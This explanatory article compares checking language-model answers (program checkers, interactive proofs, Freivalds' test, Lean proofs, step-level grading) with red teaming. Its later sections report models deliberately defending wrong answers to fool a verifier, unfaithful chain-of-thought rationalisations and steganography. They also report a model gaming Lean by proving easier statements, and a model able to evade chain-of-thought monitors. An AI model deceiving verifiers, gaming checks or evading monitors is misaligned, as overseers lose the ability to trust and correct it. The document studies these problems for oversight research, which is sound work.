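# Checking language model answers by justification and debate, compared with red teaming

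## Checking an answer and testing a model

Language models learn from large amounts of text how to continue a piece of writing, and developers train them further to answer questions, write code and carry out tasks. Some of their answers are wrong, and a wrong answer often reads as fluently as a right one. Developers reduce these errors in two broad ways. The first is to require the model to justify its answer and have a program, a second model or a person examine the justification before anyone relies on the answer. The second is red teaming, in which people or programs deliberately search for inputs on which the model fails. The developer then patches these failures by changing the model or the system around it so that they no longer occur.

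A check concerns one answer to one question, while red teaming concerns the model's behavior across every input it might receive. UC Davis' *Lecture 10*, a set of notes on checking ordinary software, defines this difference for programs. A program is "buggy on I" if its output for input I is wrong, and "buggy" if its output is wrong for at least one input. A buggy program can easily be right on a given input. Every language model in use is buggy in this sense, but can still answer a particular question correctly.

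A user who checks an answer learns only about that answer, and is left without one if the check fails. A developer who has finished a round of red teaming has a list of failures, and may have removed them, but cannot tell a user whether today's question will trigger a failure that nobody found. McConnell, Mehlhorn and colleagues (2010), in *Certifying Algorithms*, repeat the standard complaint that testing software can prove the presence of errors but never their absence. They add the less familiar complaint that a tester can only use inputs for which somebody already knows the right output. Red teamers likewise need a way to recognise a failure, which means they must be able to check individual answers.

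A fault in Intel's Pentium processor illustrates the difference between testing a system and checking one answer. The chip divided using a lookup table with five missing entries. Pratt (2005), in *Anatomy of the Pentium Bug*, estimates that this caused one error in every 9 billion double-precision divisions of random numbers, or one for every 75 minutes of division time. At that rate, a tester needs about 27 billion random divisions, which take the chip almost four hours, to have a 95% chance of meeting a single error, and must check every quotient to notice it. Checking a single answer is much simpler. Coe (1994), in *details of FDIV bug in Pentium*, divided 4,195,835 by 3,145,727, multiplied the result by 3,145,727 and got 4,195,579, which is 256 too low. The multiplication exposes the wrong quotient without any knowledge of the table, but it doesn't show which other pairs of numbers fail.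 Blum and Wasserman (1996), in *Reflections on the Pentium division bug*, proposed building checks into hardware and software to guard against such arithmetic errors during use.

### Blum and Kannan's program checkers

Manuel Blum, who co-wrote that proposal, had worked out the theory with Sampath Kannan several years earlier in *Designing Programs That Check Their Work* (1989). They distinguished checking single outputs from the two established routes to correct software, testing a program and proving it correct. The motive is practical, according to a Berkeley research proposal reproduced in the grants database Grantome (1988). Someone who runs a program on only a few inputs needs to know that those few outputs are right, but does not need a proof that the program is right on all inputs.

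A proof of correctness is the strongest of the three, since it covers every input. It is also the hardest to get, and McConnell and colleagues point out that, strictly speaking, it has to cover the compiler, the operating system and the processor too. Testing is easier but provides no mathematical guarantee, as the National Science Foundation (1991) noted in an award for research on checkers. Only testing and checking are possible for a language model, because a proof would need a formal statement of the right answer to an arbitrary question, and nobody has one.

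Kompella and Adleman (1991), in *Fast Checkers for Cryptography*, reproduce Blum's definition of a checker. The checker receives a program, an input and a whole number k that sets how much confidence the user wants, and it may run the program on other inputs of its own choosing. It must meet two conditions:

- If the program is right on every input, the checker outputs "correct" with probability at least 1 − 1/2ᵏ.
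- If the program's output on the given input is wrong, the checker outputs "buggy" with probability at least 1 − 1/2ᵏ.

In the remaining case, the program is right on this input but wrong on some other, and the checker may accept or reject, as McConnell and colleagues note. A verdict of "buggy" is therefore evidence of a fault somewhere in the program, but the answer at hand may still be right. This case looks like a technicality with ordinary software, but it is the normal one with a language model, because the model is always wrong on some input. The guarantee that the checker accepts right answers therefore never applies to a language model, which leaves only the guarantee that it rejects wrong ones.

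Kompella and Adleman require a checker to run much faster than any program that solves the problem, because a checker that simply recomputed the answer with a trusted program would satisfy the definition but be useless. They build one for modular exponentiation, the operation behind RSA encryption, which raises a number to a power, divides by another number and keeps the remainder. Suppose the program is given 3⁵ with division by 7 and returns 4, when the right answer is 5. The checker picks a second power at random, say 2, and runs the program on 3² and 3⁷, since 3⁵ times 3² must equal 3⁷. The program returns 2 and 3, both correct. But 4 times 2 is 8, which leaves remainder 1 instead of 3, so the checker has found an error without computing 3⁵ itself.

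The trick depends on the program being right about the other two powers. A program that returned 1 for everything would pass every time, because 1 times 1 is 1. Kompella and Adleman therefore first test the program on random inputs, starting with cases simple enough to compute directly, and only then use its other outputs to check the one in question. Agreement among a program's answers is weak evidence that they are correct if its mistakes also agree with one another. The same problem arises when a language model checks answers from a model whose blind spots it shares.

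Blum and Kannan mostly worked with programs as they already were, whereas McConnell and colleagues want a program to deliver a "witness" with each output that proves the output correct. One of their examples is whether the points of a network can be coloured with two colours so that every link joins points of different colours. A conventional program answers only yes or no, and the user has to trust the answer. A certifying program also outputs the colouring if the answer is yes, or, if the answer is no, a closed loop with an odd number of links, which can never be coloured this way. The user needs to understand why such a loop proves that the answer is no, but not how the program found it or why one always exists in such cases.

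### Provers, verifiers and their errors

The prover is the model that gives an answer and argues for it, and the verifier is the person or system that decides whether to accept the answer. The terms come from the theory of interactive proofs, in which a weak verifier questions a powerful prover. A critic is a model that points out flaws for the verifier to weigh. In debate, two models argue against each other about an answer, and the verifier is called the judge.

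A verifier's soundness error is the probability that it accepts a wrong answer, and its completeness is the probability that it accepts a right answer that is honestly defended. *Interactive Proofs as a Unified Framework for Evaluating and Leveraging Verifiable Proof* (2026) also requires a bound on soundness error to hold even when the prover chooses its strategy in order to deceive. This condition matters a good deal for language models. Neither measure is very informative alone, because a verifier that rejects everything has a soundness error and a completeness of 0, while one that accepts everything scores 1 on both.

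When the verifier does not accept an answer, the system can abstain by giving no answer, or pass the question to a person. Abstention helps only if the verifier can tell good answers from bad. *Trust but Verify* (2026), which studies a language model as verifier, warns that such a verifier may reject sound arguments and miss flawed ones when questions approach the limit of its competence. On Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of very hard expert questions, the gap in accuracy between the answers it accepted and those it rejected nearly disappeared, and its verdicts were close to chance. Abstaining on such verdicts reduces the number of answers without making the remaining ones much more accurate.

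### A million answers

Suppose a model gives 1,000,000 answers and 1% of them, or 10,000, are wrong. A checker that catches 90% of the wrong answers and mistakenly rejects 5% of the right ones lets 1,000 wrong answers through and discards 49,500 right ones. If the developer instead finds and patches the faults behind 90% of the errors, 1,000 wrong answers still remain, but the system discards no answers.

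| | Wrong answers that reach users | Right answers discarded | Error rate among delivered answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither method | 10,000 | 0 | 1% |
| Checker | 1,000 | 49,500 | about 0.11% |
| Patching | 1,000 | 0 | 0.1% |

Patching looks clearly better on these figures, because about 85% of the 58,500 answers that the checker rejects were right, and these are either lost or take human time to review. But the figures for patching rest on strong assumptions. The red team has to find the faults, the developer has to be able to remove them, and the patches must not spoil any of the 990,000 answers that were already right. This is conceivable if 9,000 of the errors come from twenty recurring faults. If they come from thousands of unrelated faults, finding a few hundred will barely reduce the total. The checker doesn't need a list of faults, since it only has to recognise wrong answers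 when it is given them, but the 90% success rate used here is also an assumption.

Both totals of 1,000 are also averages over a particular mix of questions. An average error rate applies when questions arrive in their usual proportions, while a worst-case rate applies to the least favourable question or the most cunning prover. The Pentium erred on an average of one in 9 billion random divisions, but a user who repeatedly needed the quotient of Coe's pair of numbers would get a wrong answer every time. Similarly, an attacker who finds one fault that the patches missed can keep asking the same question, so the remaining 0.1% doesn't measure how often that attacker succeeds.

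*Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) sorts published guarantees by whether they limit false acceptance for every strategy a prover might follow or only limit the average error over some distribution of tasks. It also describes a design that combines the two. Soundness must hold against every prover, but the designers measure completeness, which is how often the trained model convinces the verifier, only on average. The weaker standard is reasonable for completeness because losing a right answer does less harm than putting a wrong one into use.

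### Three meanings of zero error

Claims that a method could drive errors "to zero" can mean different things. In the strictest sense, the model gives no wrong answer on any input. This is the goal of patching, which in the example would mean correcting all 10,000 wrong answers. Red teaming that finds no errors cannot establish that the model meets this standard unless the search covered every input on which the model might fail.

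A weaker sense is that the verifier accepts no wrong answer. The model may then err as often as before, provided that the verifier rejects all 10,000 errors. This is possible where an exact check exists, as with the two-coloured network, where a correct checker that goes through every link cannot pass a bad colouring. But such certainty takes more work from the verifier. *State of the Art Report* (2023), a review of verified computation, describes a proof system with perfect soundness and perfect completeness whose verifier has to do too much work for the system to be practical. The verifier can do less by reading a few randomly chosen parts of the proof and tolerating a small soundness error. A claim of zero in this sense also needs a completeness figure, because a system that always abstains accepts no wrong answers either.

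Finally, "zero" can mean that the error rate tends to zero as effort grows. The rate never reaches zero, but enough effort can make it as small as desired. The verifier in *State of the Art Report* accepts a false claim with probability below one half on a single run, and σ runs reduce this probability, called the soundness error, to 2^−σ. Ten runs bring it to about one in a thousand and twenty to about one in a million. In red teaming, more effort means more searching, and the rate tends to zero only if the search eventually finds every fault and the patches create no new ones.

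The halving works because the verifier draws fresh random numbers on every run, so a false proof that passed once by chance must pass by chance again. Suppose the checker in the example also made independent mistakes on every pass, and an answer had to survive every pass. Two passes would let through 100 wrong answers, and three would let through 10. But the number of right answers discarded would rise from 49,500 after one pass to about 141,000 after three, because this checker, unlike the verifier in an ideal proof system, sometimes rejects right answers. If instead the 1,000 wrong answers that get through the first pass are of a kind the checker always misjudges, the same 1,000 will still get through after a hundred passes.

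## Answers that come with a proof

For some questions, each run of a check provably has a fresh chance of catching any wrong answer, no matter who produced it. A simple example is a test for matrix products that the Latvian computer scientist Rūsiņš Freivalds published in 1977.

### Freivalds' test

A matrix is a table of numbers. Multiplying two matrices A and B with n rows and n columns each takes n³ multiplications by the ordinary method. Suppose a prover hands over a third matrix C and claims that it equals AB. The verifier can test the claim without multiplying A by B:

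1. Toss a coin for each of n positions to get a random column t of zeros and ones.
2. Multiply B by t, and then multiply A by the result.
3. Multiply C by t.
4. Accept if the two resulting columns are the same, and reject otherwise.

For example, let A have the rows (1, 2) and (3, 4), and let B have the rows (5, 6) and (7, 8). The correct product has the rows (19, 22) and (43, 50), but the prover writes 51 in place of 50. With two rows there are only four possible columns t:

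| Random column t | A times Bt | C times t | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | (0, 0) | (0, 0) | Accept |
| (1, 0) | (19, 43) | (19, 43) | Accept |
| (0, 1) | (22, 50) | (22, 51) | Reject |
| (1, 1) | (41, 93) | (41, 94) | Reject |

The test catches this error half the time. Zhang, Foster and Sedoc, in *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof*, give a short proof that no wrong matrix has a better chance of passing. If C is wrong, the difference D = AB − C has a nonzero entry, say in row j and column k. The verifier accepts only if D times t is zero in every position. Once all the coin tosses except the k-th are fixed, position j of D times t is a fixed number plus either 0 or the nonzero entry, depending on the remaining toss. These two values differ, so at least one of them is nonzero and exposes the error. A wrong product therefore passes with probability at most 1/2, and it passes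 m independent tests with probability at most 2^−m.

Each test takes about 3n² multiplications, or 3 million for matrices with 1,000 rows, compared with a billion for computing the full product. Twenty tests take 60 million multiplications and reduce the chance of accepting a wrong product to less than one in a million. Faster ways of multiplying matrices reduce this saving but do not eliminate it. The saving is much smaller for small matrices. With 20 rows, five tests take 11,700 additions and multiplications, while computing the product directly takes 15,600.

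A correct product passes every time, so repeating the test never rejects a right answer. If the million answers in the earlier example were matrix products and 10,000 of them were wrong, running the test twenty times on each would let through about 0.01 wrong answers on average.

The guarantee holds for any prover, even one that knows exactly how the test works, whereas Kompella and Adleman's checker relies on the program being right about most other inputs. But the prover must commit to C before it learns the coin tosses. If it knew that the verifier would use the column (1, 0), it could write anything in the second column of C.

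### Interactive proofs

In 1985 Shafi Goldwasser, Silvio Micali and Charles Rackoff introduced interactive proofs, in which the verifier can question the prover before deciding whether to accept a claim. Questions can establish things that would be hard to prove in writing. For example, somebody might want to convince a colour-blind friend that two otherwise identical socks have different colours. The friend shows him the socks, puts them behind her back, and tosses a coin to decide whether to swap them. She then shows them again and asks whether she swapped them. If he sees two colours, he can always answer correctly. If the socks are the same colour, he can only guess, and is very unlikely to be right every time over many repetitions.

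Amit, Goldwasser and colleagues (2024), in *Models That Prove Their Own Correctness*, apply the definition to a model's answers. The verifier is an efficient program that may use random numbers, and it must have two properties:

- **Completeness.** There is an honest prover that, for every question, convinces the verifier of the right answer with probability 1.
- **Soundness.** For every question, every wrong answer and every prover, the soundness error is at most a fixed number s.

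Completeness requires only that one suitable prover exists, while soundness must hold against every possible prover, including one with unlimited computing power and a copy of the verifier's code. The verifier must also do less work than it takes to find the answer, as with Kompella and Adleman's checkers.

Adi Shamir proved in 1992 that such proofs exist for every yes-or-no question that a computer can settle using memory that grows no faster than some fixed power of the question's length. This covers a huge range of problems, but the honest prover may need an impractical amount of computing time. Later researchers therefore built "doubly efficient" proofs for narrower classes of problems. These also keep the honest prover's work manageable, which matters if the prover is a language model.

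### Models that learn to prove their answers

Even if an honest prover exists, a trained model may not behave like one. Amit and colleagues call a model "self-proving" if, on questions drawn from a given distribution, it usually convinces a fixed verifier that its answer is right. They tried this on one small task, finding the greatest common divisor of two whole numbers up to 10,000.

The greatest common divisor of 30 and 42 is 6. The proof is two more numbers, 3 and −2, because 3 × 30 − 2 × 42 = 6. The verifier checks that 6 divides both 30 and 42 and that the equation holds. The equation implies that any number that divides both 30 and 42 also divides 6, so no common divisor can be larger. A prover that claimed 12 would fail because 12 does not divide 30, and one that claimed 3 would fail because every combination of this kind is a multiple of 6. The soundness error is therefore zero,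 without any random checks.

Amit and colleagues trained a small model with 6.3 million parameters in several ways. In transcript learning, the model learns to reproduce examples that contain a question, the right answer and a proof that the verifier accepts. An annotated version also includes intermediate steps of Euclid's algorithm, the standard method for finding the two extra numbers. In reinforcement learning from verifier feedback, the model writes its own answers and proofs, and training makes the accepted ones more likely. This method needs no example proofs, but the model must already succeed some of the time, because rejected attempts do not change it.

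The table gives their results per 1,000 test questions. The last column follows by subtraction, since every answer the verifier accepts is right.

| Training | Right answers | Right answers with an accepted proof | Right answers without one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers only | 998 | none | 998 |
| Transcript learning | 988 | 603 | 385 |
| Transcript learning, then verifier feedback | 989 | 783 | 206 |
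| Annotated transcript learning | 986 | 960 | 26 |

The models are about equally accurate, but some are much more useful than others to someone who accepts only proven answers. With plain transcript learning, this user would get no answer to 397 questions, 385 of which the model had answered correctly. With annotated examples, the number falls to 40. Verifier feedback helped, but it took four million training steps, compared with 100,000 for either form of transcript learning.

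Soundness is a property of the verifier, a short program that people wrote and analysed, so it holds for every pair of numbers and training the model cannot weaken it. Whether the model finds a valid proof depends on what it learned, and Amit and colleagues could only measure this on a sample in which small numbers appeared more often than large ones. The 96% might be much lower on a different mix of questions. Someone who chose questions that the model handles badly could leave the user without answers, but could not get a wrong answer accepted. Amit and colleagues also prove that transcript learning eventually produces a self-proving model, but the proof assumes a convexity condition that neural networks do not generally satisfy.

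They regard reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, now a common way to train language models, as an implementation of their verifier-feedback method. Training with a checker may make a model more accurate, but a user gets the guarantee only if the checker also examines the answer that user receives.

The larger obstacle is that each task needs its own verifier and, with present methods, its own trained model. *Neural Interactive Proofs* (2024) contrasts hand-crafted verifiers with trained ones, as in prover-verifier games. Training a verifier avoids the work of designing one, but a verifier that is accurate in training might still accept a wrong answer from some prover.

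### A person as the verifier

A program carries out Freivalds' test the same way every time, but a person may misread a number, lose track or get tired. Zhang and colleagues use the example of a conference schedule to work out what remains of the guarantee when a person does the checking.

A language model proposes a schedule of ten sessions and claims that it has no conflicts. The organizer lists the requirements. Each session must fit the availability of its speakers and room, and overlapping sessions may not share a speaker or a room. This gives 100 requirements, ten for the individual sessions and two for each of the 45 pairs. The organizer then draws one at random, asks the model for the relevant entries and compares them with the original records. If Lee has a keynote from 10:00 to 10:30 and a panel from 10:15 to 10:45, drawing the speaker requirement for these two sessions exposes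 the conflict, whatever the model replies. But if this is the only conflict, each draw has a 1 in 100 chance of finding it.

The organizer sets limits on two errors, for example a 5% chance of accepting a schedule with a conflict and a 20% chance of rejecting a good one. An organizer who never made mistakes would need 299 random checks to meet the 5% limit. If each check goes right only 90% of the time, the number rises to 332.

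A good schedule must then pass all 332 checks, and the organizer may fail it on any of them by misreading an entry. The probability that the organizer makes no mistakes is 0.9³³², which is practically zero. Even an organizer who is right 99% of the time would need 302 checks and would make no mistakes in only about 5% of cases. Some mistakes would not make a check fail, so a good schedule might pass more often than this, but that isn't guaranteed. Going through the list of 100 once would be far quicker, and would settle the question if the organizer made no mistakes.

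The organizer may prefer to check entries that look suspicious. This may well be sensible, but a model could steer those checks away from a conflict, so they provide no guaranteed evidence. If only one check in five is random, the number of checks required rises from 332 to 1,663.

Zhang and colleagues' acceptance rule works like a series of bets. The organizer's evidence starts at 1 and is multiplied by a fixed factor after each passed check, and a failed check ends the review. The factor is small enough that evidence for a false claim does not grow on average, however the model adapts its answers. A gambler who starts with one dollar and never gets better than fair odds has at most a 5% chance of ever reaching 20 dollars. Likewise, an organizer who accepts only when the evidence reaches 20 has at most a 5% chance of accepting a false claim, no matter when the organizer chooses to stop.

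Dividing the work into small checks can help when each one has a good chance of exposing an error. Zhang and colleagues compare two ways for a person to check a product of matrices with 20 rows, using a calculating tool. The check must accept at most 5% of wrong products and at least 90% of correct ones. Under their assumed rates of human error, multiplying the matrices again is guaranteed to accept at most 6.2% of wrong products and at least 93.8% of correct ones, which misses the first target. Five Freivalds tests meet both targets, with bounds of 3.3% and 91.1%. Four tests would accept too many wrong products, and six would not guarantee that enough correct ones pass.

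This advantage depends on assumptions about how hard each task is for a person. If direct multiplication were half as hard as Zhang and colleagues assume, it would meet both targets too. They have not measured people's error rates, and an experimental average would not be enough, because the guarantee needs a limit on human error that holds even when the model presents accurate information in the most confusing way it can.

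Their simulations use language models as both prover and verifier. The verifier chooses its own questions instead of following prescribed checks, so the guarantee does not apply. The test questions come from GPQA Diamond, a set of 198 difficult science questions, and from 513 multiple-choice questions in Humanity's Last Exam. The table shows how often the verifier accepted the prover's first answer unchanged.

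| Questions | Prover and verifier | Wrong first answers accepted | Right first answers accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond | Sonnet 4.6 and Haiku 4.5 | 7 of 47 (15%) | 101 of 151 (67%) |
| GPQA Diamond | GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.4-mini | 2 of 45 (4%) | 83 of 153 (54%) |
| GPQA Diamond | Gemini 3.1 Pro and Flash-Lite | 3 of 8 (38%) | 109 of 190 (57%) |
| Humanity's Last Exam | Sonnet 4.6 and Haiku 4.5 | 134 of 417 (32%) | 24 of 96 (25%) |
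| Humanity's Last Exam | GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro | 110 of 298 (37%) | 158 of 215 (73%) |

On GPQA Diamond, Haiku's acceptance of an answer was useful evidence that the answer was right. On the harder questions, Haiku accepted wrong answers at least as readily as right ones, though the difference may be due to chance. Gemini 3.1 Pro still favoured right answers on those questions, but it accepted more than a third of the wrong ones.

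In two further tests on GPQA Diamond, the researchers instructed Sonnet to deliberately defend a wrong answer. Haiku, the verifier, accepted 12 of 198 such answers (6%). When the instructions added that the verifier was a smaller model and that the defence should stay convincing, Haiku accepted 18 (9%). These rates are fairly low, but they cover only two ways of deceiving one verifier, and a soundness guarantee would have to cover all of them.

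### Mathematics that a computer checks

A verifier for greatest common divisors handles one kind of question, while a proof assistant such as Lean uses a single verifier for a vast range of mathematics. The mathematician or model writes the theorem and its proof in Lean's formal language, and Lean checks that every step follows from the definitions, axioms and earlier results. A false proof therefore cannot pass by luck. It could pass only if Lean itself had a fault or somebody had added a false assumption.

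Language models now write such proofs for research mathematics. In August 2026, OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* presented results from one of its models along with Lean proofs. The keyword "sorry" makes Lean accept a step without proof, so a single use could leave the hardest part of a theorem unproved. Quartz (2026) reported that the Lean files did not contain the keyword.

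A much larger release followed on October 6, 2026. According to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*, OpenAI gave the model roughly 4,000 problems and published 722 manuscripts, grouped into 372 families of related results. Many have Lean proofs, and OpenAI warned that some of the results without them could contain errors. International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs* reports that OpenAI selected the manuscripts for their significance. Because of this selection, and because several manuscripts may concern one result, dividing 722 by 4,000 does not give the model's success rate.

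Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs* (2026) reports that about 42% of the main results have a Lean formalization. Checking the rest depends on expert readers, who are scarce. In *Our First Proof submissions* (2026), OpenAI wrote of an earlier set of ten research problems that correctness is hard to establish without expert review. The day after the October release, OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts because of a sign error in a proof and revised fourteen others, Techno-Science reports. Lean would reject a formal proof with a sign error in a step, but it would not detect a sign error in the theorem statement.

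### Proving the wrong statement

Lean verifies that a proof establishes the formal statement at the top of the file, but someone still has to check that this statement matches what the user wanted to know. Goldbach's conjecture, for example, says that every even number greater than 2 is the sum of two primes, and it went unproved for centuries after Goldbach proposed it. Suppose a formal version mistakenly says that for every even number there are two primes whose sum is *at least* that number. This is easy to prove, because there are infinitely many primes. Lean would rightly accept the proof, and a reader who looked only at the theorem's name and Lean's result would believe that the conjecture had been proved.

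Most mismatches are less obvious. Lean's natural numbers have no negatives, so subtracting 5 from 3 gives 0. A formula that contains a subtraction may therefore mean something different in Lean than in a textbook. A theorem's conditions may also contradict one another, in which case the theorem is true but applies to nothing. If one model writes both the statement and the proof, and training rewards it for every proof that Lean accepts, it may learn to write statements that are easier to prove than the intended ones.

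This gap between the formal statement and the intended one limits even a perfect verifier. If the formal statement fails to match the question in 1% of the results that Lean accepts, those results answer the wrong question even if every proof is valid, and running Lean again will not correct them. Formalization still reduces the human work, because a reader can check the statement and the definitions it uses instead of following a proof of many pages. But the reader must understand the subject well enough to notice a missing condition.

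The conference schedule raises the same problem without any advanced mathematics. The organizer checks it against the speakers' recorded availability. If the records list Lee as arriving on Monday but she arrives on Tuesday, the schedule can pass every check and still be unworkable. As Zhang and colleagues point out, comparing a claim with a source does not show that the source is correct.

### Questions that depend on human judgment

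Many questions can't be stated completely in formal terms because part of the answer depends on what people think. In *How to Avoid Debate*, Chen, Kalai and Xi (2026) give the example of a long legal contract written by a language model. A lawyer has to judge whether each passage is acceptable, but having one read every contract in full would cost too much. They describe such a task as an exact procedure that sometimes consults an "oracle", a source of answers, such as a human expert or the web, whose inner workings the verifier cannot examine.

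Classical interactive proofs need a mathematical description of the whole computation, so they do not carry over to such tasks. Barbara, Chiesa and Guan proved that no efficient method with a single prover can work for all such tasks. For example, suppose a prover claims that every clause in a 1,000-clause contract is acceptable. One bad clause makes the claim false, so a dishonest prover has to misreport only one judgment, and the verifier may have to consult the lawyer about nearly every clause to find it.

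Chen and colleagues show that a single prover is enough if the task is "robust", which means that changing a small fraction of the judgments does not change the result. Suppose more than 5% of the judgments must change to alter the result. To pass off a wrong result, the prover must then misreport more than 5% of them, and 59 random checks have at least a 95% chance of finding a false one. The full protocol is more complicated because later questions to the lawyer may depend on earlier answers. The prover therefore first sends checksums of its record of the judgments, which limit its freedom to alter the record after it learns which parts the verifier will check.

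Chen and colleagues consider robustness a natural requirement, since people make mistakes and a result that depends on one person's answer means little. They suggest achieving it by rephrasing questions or by taking the majority view of several people. This helps with occasional mistakes but not with one that most of the people share. The proof also treats the oracle's answers as correct by definition, so it shows only that the result agrees with what the lawyers would say. Adding a second, competing prover removes the need for robustness, but Chen and colleagues object that this assumes two equally capable models, one of which is truthful.

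Even these methods require someone to write down how the individual judgments combine into a result. A user who asks whether an essay is persuasive or which of two jobs to take has no such procedure. These questions also often have no agreed right answer, and without one a soundness error can't be defined. For this reason, Zhang and colleagues exclude creative work, personal preferences and contested judgments from their guarantees.

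## Written reasoning and the critics that read it

Most justifications that language models write, such as the reasons for recommending a treatment or for summarising a contract a certain way, are ordinary prose that no program can check with certainty. Many models also write out their reasoning before the answer, called a chain of thought, because this makes their answers more accurate. A verifier can read all of this text but may be convinced by a wrong explanation. Even a correct explanation may have little to do with how the model found its answer.

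### Plausible, faithful and checkable

Three properties of an explanation are easy to confuse:

- It is **plausible** if a reader finds it convincing.
- It is **faithful** if it describes how the model really arrived at the answer.
- It is **checkable** if a reader can use it to tell whether the answer is right or wrong.

*Prover-Verifier Games Improve Legibility of LLM Outputs* (Kirchner, Chen and colleagues, 2024) includes a model's incorrect solution to a word problem about paint. Tom and Jerry want to paint three rooms of 600, 300 and 250 square feet and split the cost. A gallon of paint covers 400 square feet and costs $50. The total of 1,150 square feet takes 2.875 gallons, so they must buy three gallons for $150, and each pays $75. The model's solution divides 1,150 by 400, gets 3.25, rounds up to four gallons and concludes that each pays $100.

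This solution is plausible, since every other step is valid and a hurried reader may not redo the division. It is checkable, because the false division is written out. But it is not faithful. The model wrote 3.25 because the researchers had trained it to produce convincing wrong answers, and the explanation does not mention this.

An unfaithful explanation can still show that an answer is right. Suppose another model has memorised the answer of $75 and writes the correct calculation afterwards. The calculation does not describe how the model got the answer, but a reader who follows it can tell that $75 is correct. Similarly, the proofs for greatest common divisors are valid however the model found them. Kirchner and colleagues therefore distinguish checkability, which they also call legibility, from an accurate account of the model's reasoning, and consider checkability more important when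 the stakes are high.

A faithful explanation may also be useless for checking an answer. People recognise faces easily but can rarely say why a face belongs to a particular person. "It looks like her" may be an honest account, but nobody else can use it to verify the answer.

Faithfulness matters when readers want to know why a model gave an answer, not only whether the answer is right. A model that ranks job applicants might give reasons that are all true of the applicants even though the ranking depended on their names. Checking whether each reason is true would not reveal this. Developers also read chains of thought for signs that a model is cheating on a task or evading its restrictions, which works only if the text reflects what the model is doing.

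### Evidence on faithfulness

Researchers commonly test faithfulness by giving a model a cue that should not affect its answer, then checking whether its explanation mentions the cue. In *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, Turpin, Michael and colleagues (2023) reordered the options in a series of example questions so that the correct answer was always (A). The models became more likely to choose (A) on the next question, but their explanations hardly ever mentioned the pattern and instead argued for (A) on other grounds. Cues of this kind lowered accuracy by as much as 36%.

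Those models are now several generations old, but no single figure has replaced the early results. One reason, given in the title of *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues* (2026), is that the result depends on how the researcher delivers the cue. *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026) finds that no leading developer reports a comprehensive set of faithfulness tests. Anthropic and OpenAI publish some results but measure faithfulness differently, and Google DeepMind's safety reports do not cover it systematically.

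The same review lists three ways in which a chain of thought can be unfaithful. The model may settle on an answer and then rationalise it. The text may help the model compute without describing the computation. Or the model may encode information in innocent-looking wording, which researchers call steganography.

*A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (Mayne and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 frontier models and found that a model's explanations help predict how it will behave on other inputs. But according to *Justified or Just Convincing* (Zhu, Truong and colleagues, 2026), the information these explanations carry about the model does not make them easier to verify.

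In September 2026 OpenAI said that the reasoning of its new flagship model, GPT-6 Astra, had become harder to monitor. The model's safety documentation reports a "substantial decrease" in monitorability compared with earlier models, according to The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model*. *Astra Is Hard to Monitor* quotes a passage that defines monitorability as the extent to which a chain of thought contains incriminating information about the model's misbehaviour. This is narrower than faithfulness, because a chain of thought could reveal all misbehaviour and still misdescribe how the model does arithmetic.

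OpenAI's *Safety overview GPT-6 Astra* concludes that models of this class could evade its monitors under adversarial conditions. The evidence comes largely from tests in which OpenAI instructed the model to evade the monitors, so it shows more about what the model can do than what it usually does. OpenAI found no sign of steganography, and suggests that the risk may be largely limited to tasks that need little reasoning. It also found that Astra was less likely overall than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, to violate security and safety restrictions.

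Future models may write down even less of their reasoning. According to Fortune's *Reports OpenAI's Astra model uses a new, more efficient AI architecture* (2026), Astra uses looped transformers, which pass the model's internal data through the same layers several times, so it can do more work between written words. The safety experts Fortune cites worried less about Astra itself than about the precedent, because other companies may extend the technique until humans cannot read a model's reasoning steps at all. According to Gizmodo's *OpenAI Says Humans Need to Be Able to Monitor How AI Thinks*, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki had co-authored a paper a year earlier that called chain-of-thought monitoring valuable but "fragile".

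None of this weakens an argument that a verifier can check directly. Lean accepts or rejects a proof from Astra as it would a proof from anyone else. These problems matter when the verifier reads the reasoning to learn what the model did, such as whether it ran the tests it claims to have run.

### Grading each step

A verifier that cannot judge a long solution may still judge it one step at a time. In *Let's Verify Step by Step*, Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023) paid people to label about 800,000 steps in 75,000 model-written solutions to competition mathematics problems. They trained a model to predict these labels for new solutions. The model estimates the probability that each step is right and multiplies these probabilities to score the solution. Ten steps at 99% each give a score of about 90%, but if one of the ten drops to 20%, the score falls to 18%.

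The usual alternative was to train a verifier only on whether the final answer is right. Such a verifier learns to approve solutions that reach the right answer through two mistakes that cancel out. Lightman and colleagues had both verifiers choose among 1,860 attempts at each of 500 test problems. The verifier trained on steps chose the right answer for 78.2% of the problems, compared with 72.4% for the verifier trained on final answers and 69.6% for taking the most common answer.

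These percentages measure how well a verifier picks the best of many solutions. They are not soundness errors, because the verifier had to choose a solution for every problem. It still picked a wrong answer for more than a fifth of the problems. This kind of verifier also needs a large number of labels from people who can follow the mathematics.

Software can check some steps with less computation. *Catch It Where It Happens* (Elimelech, Shalyt and Kaminer, 2026) describes a program that extracts equations from a model's reasoning as the model writes and passes them to a computer algebra system. If an equation contains variables, the algebra system substitutes sample numbers and compares the two sides. If they differ, the program stops the model, deletes whatever followed the faulty step and adds a remark giving the two values. The model then continues from there and must repair the step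 itself. Each check takes about 25 milliseconds on an ordinary processor.

They ran three models five times on each of 2,700 problems in symbolic mathematics:

| Model | Right answers without checks | Right answers with checks | Answers that drew a correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B | 62.4% | 68.0% | 53.1% |
| Gemma-4-12B | 45.2% | 48.2% | 41.5% |
| Qwen3-4B | 23.4% | 24.8% | 21.8% |

The checks flagged 22% to 72% of the wrong answers, depending on the model. The model reached the right answer in 21% to 51% of these flagged cases once it received the corrections. Accuracy on unflagged answers did not change.

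Such a check only tests whether an equation is true. In the paint problem, it would catch the claim that 1,150 divided by 400 is 3.25. If the model misread the coverage of a gallon as 200 square feet, it would write that 1,150 divided by 200 is 5.75, which is true and would pass the check. Elimelech and colleagues note that misreadings, wrong strategies and correct calculations from a false premise can all go undetected.

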